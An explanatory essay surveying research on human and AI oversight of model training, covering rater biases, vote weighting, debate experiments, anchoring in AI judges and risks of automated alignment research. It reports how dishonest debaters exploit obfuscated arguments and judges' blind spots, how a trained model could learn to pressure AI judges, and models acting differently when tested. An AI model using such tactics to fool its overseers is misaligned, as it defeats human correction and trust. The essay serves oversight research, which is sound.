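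The stronger worry is that these tools give power to whoever controls them. Gaebler and colleagues used the same kind of adjustment that reduced sycophancy to change how much their models were rewarded for liberal and conservative arguments. This moved the models' political leanings across a range about as wide as that of existing models, and two of the three reached or passed both ends of it. They acknowledge that their method doesn't settle whose values a model should have. But it puts a developer's choices into a list of weights, which outsiders could examine and dispute if the developer published it. With Horter and colleagues' method, the equivalent choices are spread over thousands of verdicts by an AI judge, so outsiders would have to go through the comparisons one by one to object to them.

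## Changing how the judging is done

A developer can also try to keep mistakes out of the ratings by changing who judges, what they see and how their verdicts are combined. AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which imperfect participants still produce a good result. In AISI's version, the model knows more about the task than the raters and any AI systems that help them.

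AISI's list of proposals draws on *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which argued that only experiments with people can settle how human reasoning, emotion and bias will affect AI training. Researchers have since tested some of the proposals, but others are still open.

### Confidence, votes and discussion

One proposal is to give confident raters more weight. This should help most with limited attention, because a rater who knows she skimmed an answer can report low confidence. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. If each vote instead has a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy, the best rater's vote counts for 2.20 and the others for 0.41 each. Her vote then always decides the result,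 so the group is right 90% of the time.

In practice the developer sees a rater's stated confidence, not her accuracy. Confirmation bias and correlation neglect both make people overconfident, so weighting by confidence can give the most influence to the most biased people. The rater in Rabin and Schrag's model who is 98% sure when she should be 90% sure would get a weight of 3.89 instead of 2.20. AISI also suggests giving less weight to raters whose confidence doesn't reliably match their accuracy, but a developer needs questions with known answers to identify them.

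*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these ideas on 507 people. The participants judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Most gave an answer and a confidence score, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims, and answered again.

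After the debate, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, and those who rated it at 85 or more were right 75% of the time. Confidence was therefore informative here, but only 28% of the judgments met the threshold of 85, so a developer who used it would discard most of the ratings.

The researchers also combined the same answers into group votes, which they describe as producing the largest gains. Accuracy under majority voting rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. But nearly all of that gain came from the debate, since the vote was only about one point more accurate than the individual judges. Groups of three with independent errors would have reached 66.7%. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. The percentages fit a total of 72 groups, so weighting improved the result in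 about two of them, and all these differences between voting methods could be due to chance.

Pooling ratings doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. Discussion might correct more of them, because a rater with confirmation bias would have to hear from someone who leans the other way. In one of Carro and colleagues' conditions, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. AISI cites earlier research in which discussion had an outsized effect on collective accuracy, so this result may not hold for other tasks. Even when accuracy stays the same, if one persuasive person converts the others, a developer who counts their votes separately is counting one argument several times.

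### More time and AI help

Giving raters more time could help with limited attention, but AISI lists its effect as an open question. Suppose a rater approves any answer in which she finds no fault. If she had time to check ten of an answer's 20 steps instead of five, her false positive rate would fall from 75% to 50%, but she would rate half as many answers. A developer who is mainly worried about systematic error should accept fewer ratings, because extra care reduces the oversights that raters share and extra ratings don't. Extra time is less promising against confirmation bias, which more evidence can make worse.

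It isn't clear which comparisons deserve the most time. AISI notes that a person choosing efficiently should decide both very easy and very hard cases quickly, but the hard cases may matter more when the choices are used as training data. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs whose answers were closest in score, the reward model lost nearly all of its signal, but reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left the signal largely intact.

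An AI assistant could check the steps that the rater has no time for, but AISI warns that people may either ignore the assistant or follow it uncritically. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best figures on this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 68 people to judge whether claims about Covid-19 were true. In one condition, called consultancy, a single GPT-4o model argued for an answer that was right half the time, and the judge could question the model. The table gives the judges' final accuracy.

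| judge's first answer | consultant argued for the right answer | consultant argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| right | 90% | 49% |
| wrong | 75% | 19% |

The judges were somewhat able to tell truthful consultants from untruthful ones. A consultant arguing for the truth converted 75% of the judges who disagreed with it, while one arguing for a falsehood converted 51%. Judges were right 84% of the time with a truthful consultant and 37% of the time with an untruthful one, compared with 61% before they had any help. If they had trusted every consultant equally, one that was right slightly more than half the time would have done no harm on average. An assistant is most dangerous when it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking, because the rater then hears the same error from both.

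### When an opponent helps

Debate gives the judge two advisers who disagree. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It might help a rater with little time a great deal, because if one adviser points to the faulty step in the other's 20-step derivation, she only has to check that step.

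Extending the courtroom example helps show when this works. Suppose a defence lawyer can order further investigations on the same terms as the prosecutor. The prosecutor's best investigation implicated 60 people, 30 of them guilty, and the judge convicted all 60. The defence now only has to prove that one of the 30 is guilty. Fewer than half of the remaining 59 people are guilty, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor would respond by separating that group further.

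As long as any group contains both guilty and innocent people, one side gains by splitting it. The defence gains if the judge would convict the group, and the prosecutor gains if she would acquit it. The splitting stops only when the judge knows whether each person is guilty, so she decides all 100 cases correctly.

Surprisingly, the same is true of the judge who neglects base rates and the judge who under-reacts to evidence, provided that each considers all the evidence together. Their mistakes change how strong the case must be before they convict, but proof still convinces them. With only a prosecutor, they reached 54 and 87 just verdicts. With a defence lawyer as well, both reach 100. (The competing sellers in the section on limited attention had less effect because each could reveal information only about its own product.)

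An opponent doesn't help a rater who isn't convinced by proof. For example, the conservative rater who gives the evidence a weight of 0.4 will reject a right answer whoever is arguing. An opponent partly helps the rater who misreads one contrary message in three. If she leans against a model that is right 30% of the time, full disclosure raises her score from 70 correct verdicts out of 100 to 90, but she still rejects ten right answers because she misreads the proof.

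Correlation neglect causes trouble when neither side has proof. Suppose the honest debater has a finding that multiplies the odds in their favour by four. The dishonest debater has a finding that multiplies the odds in their own favour by two, and presents it in three forms. The evidence favours the honest side by two to one, but a judge who counts all three forms favours the dishonest side by two to one. A word limit would help somewhat, as would an opponent who points out the repetition.

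### Debates in front of people with strong opinions

Early experiments on debate had mixed results, which Carro and colleagues summarize. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges, and found that debates between stronger models helped both people and weaker AI judges. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges without this gap in information, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly. This roughly fits the courtroom example, because an opponent helps by revealing something the judge doesn't know.

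None of this tested judges who already had firm views. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics, and used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. In the debates, two GPT-4o models with access to relevant sources argued over three rounds, and the judge could question either one. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

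| judges | accuracy before and after debate | before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, with an advantage over consultancy of 15 points, compared with 5 for sceptics. But debate improved both groups by about seven points, and the difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges worse. The five-point advantage for sceptics could be due to chance.

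Judges with firm opinions were harder to correct. Among those who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of judges with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. This could be confirmation bias, but someone reasoning correctly would also need more evidence to give up a firmer belief. Highly confident judges who began with the right answer were less likely to abandon it after a debate (13%) than after consultancy (27%).

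The judges remained overconfident. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

Debate also looks good partly because the consultant was wrong half the time. On the earlier figures, a consultant right about 70% of the time would have matched debate, again assuming judges trusted it equally. The case for debate is therefore strongest when the developer has little reason to trust the model.

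In Carro and colleagues' newer experiment, each person judged a single debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, but was about 50% after consultancy. The improvement from debate was statistically significant but easy to overrate, since random guessing would also have raised accuracy to 50%. When the final question was about a related claim rather than the one debated, judges were right 58.4% of the time, but the margin of error included the 50% expected by chance.

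### Flaws that nobody can point to

Unlike the two sides in the courtroom, a debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to show why. According to AISI, Beth Barnes found in 2020 experiments with human debaters at OpenAI that dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, or with obfuscated arguments whose flaws were hard to find. Suppose one step in a 20-step argument is faulty, and the honest debater may challenge only one step but has to guess which. She has a 5% chance of picking the faulty one. Otherwise, she challenges a sound step and the judge sees her objection fail.

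Barnes and Christiano proposed cross-examination to deal with ambiguous language. A debater can question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which can't adjust its definitions to suit what came later. Recent human experiments haven't used this method, and AISI points out that nobody can save a copy of a human debater. A newer scheme, prover–estimator debate, is meant to address obfuscated arguments. In theory it avoids the problem under certain conditions, but AISI knows of no experimental test.

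Irving has written that oversight experiments since Barnes's were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. The encouraging results with human judges therefore give little reassurance about such arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which describes how debate might justify trusting a powerful system, assumes that the problem of obfuscated arguments has been solved and that the human input is good.

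In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist on AISI's alignment team, identifies human input as the weak point. Debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots. For example, suppose a judge is reliably wrong about 5% of the small claims that arise in debates, and an argument contains 20 such claims. If her blind spots are randomly distributed among claims, there is a 64% chance that she is wrong about at least one of the 20, and a dishonest debater who can find it may win by contesting that claim alone. Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy, but they help only if the jurors have different blind spots.

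### Whether AI judges do better

AI judges don't get tired, but their scores can also move toward an earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* describes an experiment in which eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave a "prior score", which the researchers had picked at random from the scores below the pass mark of 4.

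Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed. The prompts with a prior score also contained other details about the revision, so the prior score may not account for the whole effect.

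The affine rule fits some of these results. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score, which is what the rule predicts if the weight on evidence is 0.73. On a piece of creative writing, including a prior score lowered the new score by 0.64 points, but the size of the prior score made almost no difference, which the rule can't explain.

Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. When GPT-4.1 scored the summary, telling it to ignore earlier scores left the drop about the same, and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. A warning did work on a different task, where GPT-4.1 sorted a company's messages by whether they followed the company's rules. Seeing a wrong label had lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, and the warning removed that loss. The simplest protection is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt.

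Wu also tried the choice-blindness experiment on 15 AI judges. After a model had chosen between two responses, the next message congratulated it on preferring the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models apparently rejected it only because they could reread their own explanations. When Wu had them choose without explaining, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

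Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the message said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model changed its verdict 91% of the time. Nobody normally argues with an AI judge during training, but the model being trained could learn to write answers that do. Many of the models in both experiments are much less capable than today's best, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

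AI judges can also make one kind of error more often than another. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small models it tested were accepting a wrong answer. Combining the verdicts of several judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel of judges reliably beat the best single judge. The median verdict of three language models matched the wrong answer of a judging model called Jev on 82 of the 83 questions that Jev got confidently wrong.

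Debate was less dependable for AI judges than for people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, from 72% to 48%. The researchers also told some AI judges to start from a true general belief about the subject and others from a false one, then had them discuss their verdicts in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, and a lone judge with the false belief adopted the right answer 18% of the time.

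Mixing different models reversed this pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. Personas may help on their own. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

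### Research that people can't check

The stakes are higher if AI systems take over AI safety research. A leading proposal for aligning very powerful AI (making it reliably do what people intend) is to have each generation of AI agents gather the evidence that the next one is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

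The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much larger one. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. They may also make mistakes no person would make, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later failures expose such errors, but here the failure could be the release of a dangerous model.

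Combining the evidence is a separate problem. Suppose ten papers each double the odds that a new model is safe. If they are independent, they turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend entirely on the same assumption, together they may justify only 2 to 1. Missing this connection is called correlation neglect, and agents that share training data and weights will produce many such connections. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate would solve this, because someone must still judge the fuzzy parts of an argument, and existing methods don't include a way to recombine dependent probabilities.

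One reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that reviewers would know that AI research contains hidden errors and would discount it. Millions of AI papers might then persuade them only as much as thousands of human ones, so the main problem would be slow progress rather than false confidence. This is a good objection if reviewers know roughly how much to discount. But a reviewer who gives each of the ten papers half its normal weight still reaches odds of 32 to 1 when the correct odds are 2 to 1.

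Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought that engineers could measure whether tests had covered the situations that matter. They would then be unable to check only the cases where a model behaves differently because someone is measuring it. The commenter conceded that this would not help with correlated evidence. A third commenter objected that the real hope is for AI to build a complete theory of alignment from the ground up, not to run safety tests. The paper does consider new theories, but it warns that people may be unable to follow the arguments.

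In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published a year earlier, Carlsmith (2025) was more hopeful about experimental alignment work because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Bowkis and colleagues attribute much of that record to scientists correcting errors later, which they think alignment can't safely rely on.

Some automated research already works well. In *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), AI agents found ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, for which their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. Benchmarks could score those results, so the experiment doesn't test the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. They suggest studying questions that only experts can judge reliably, to measure how much each method of oversight helps non-experts.
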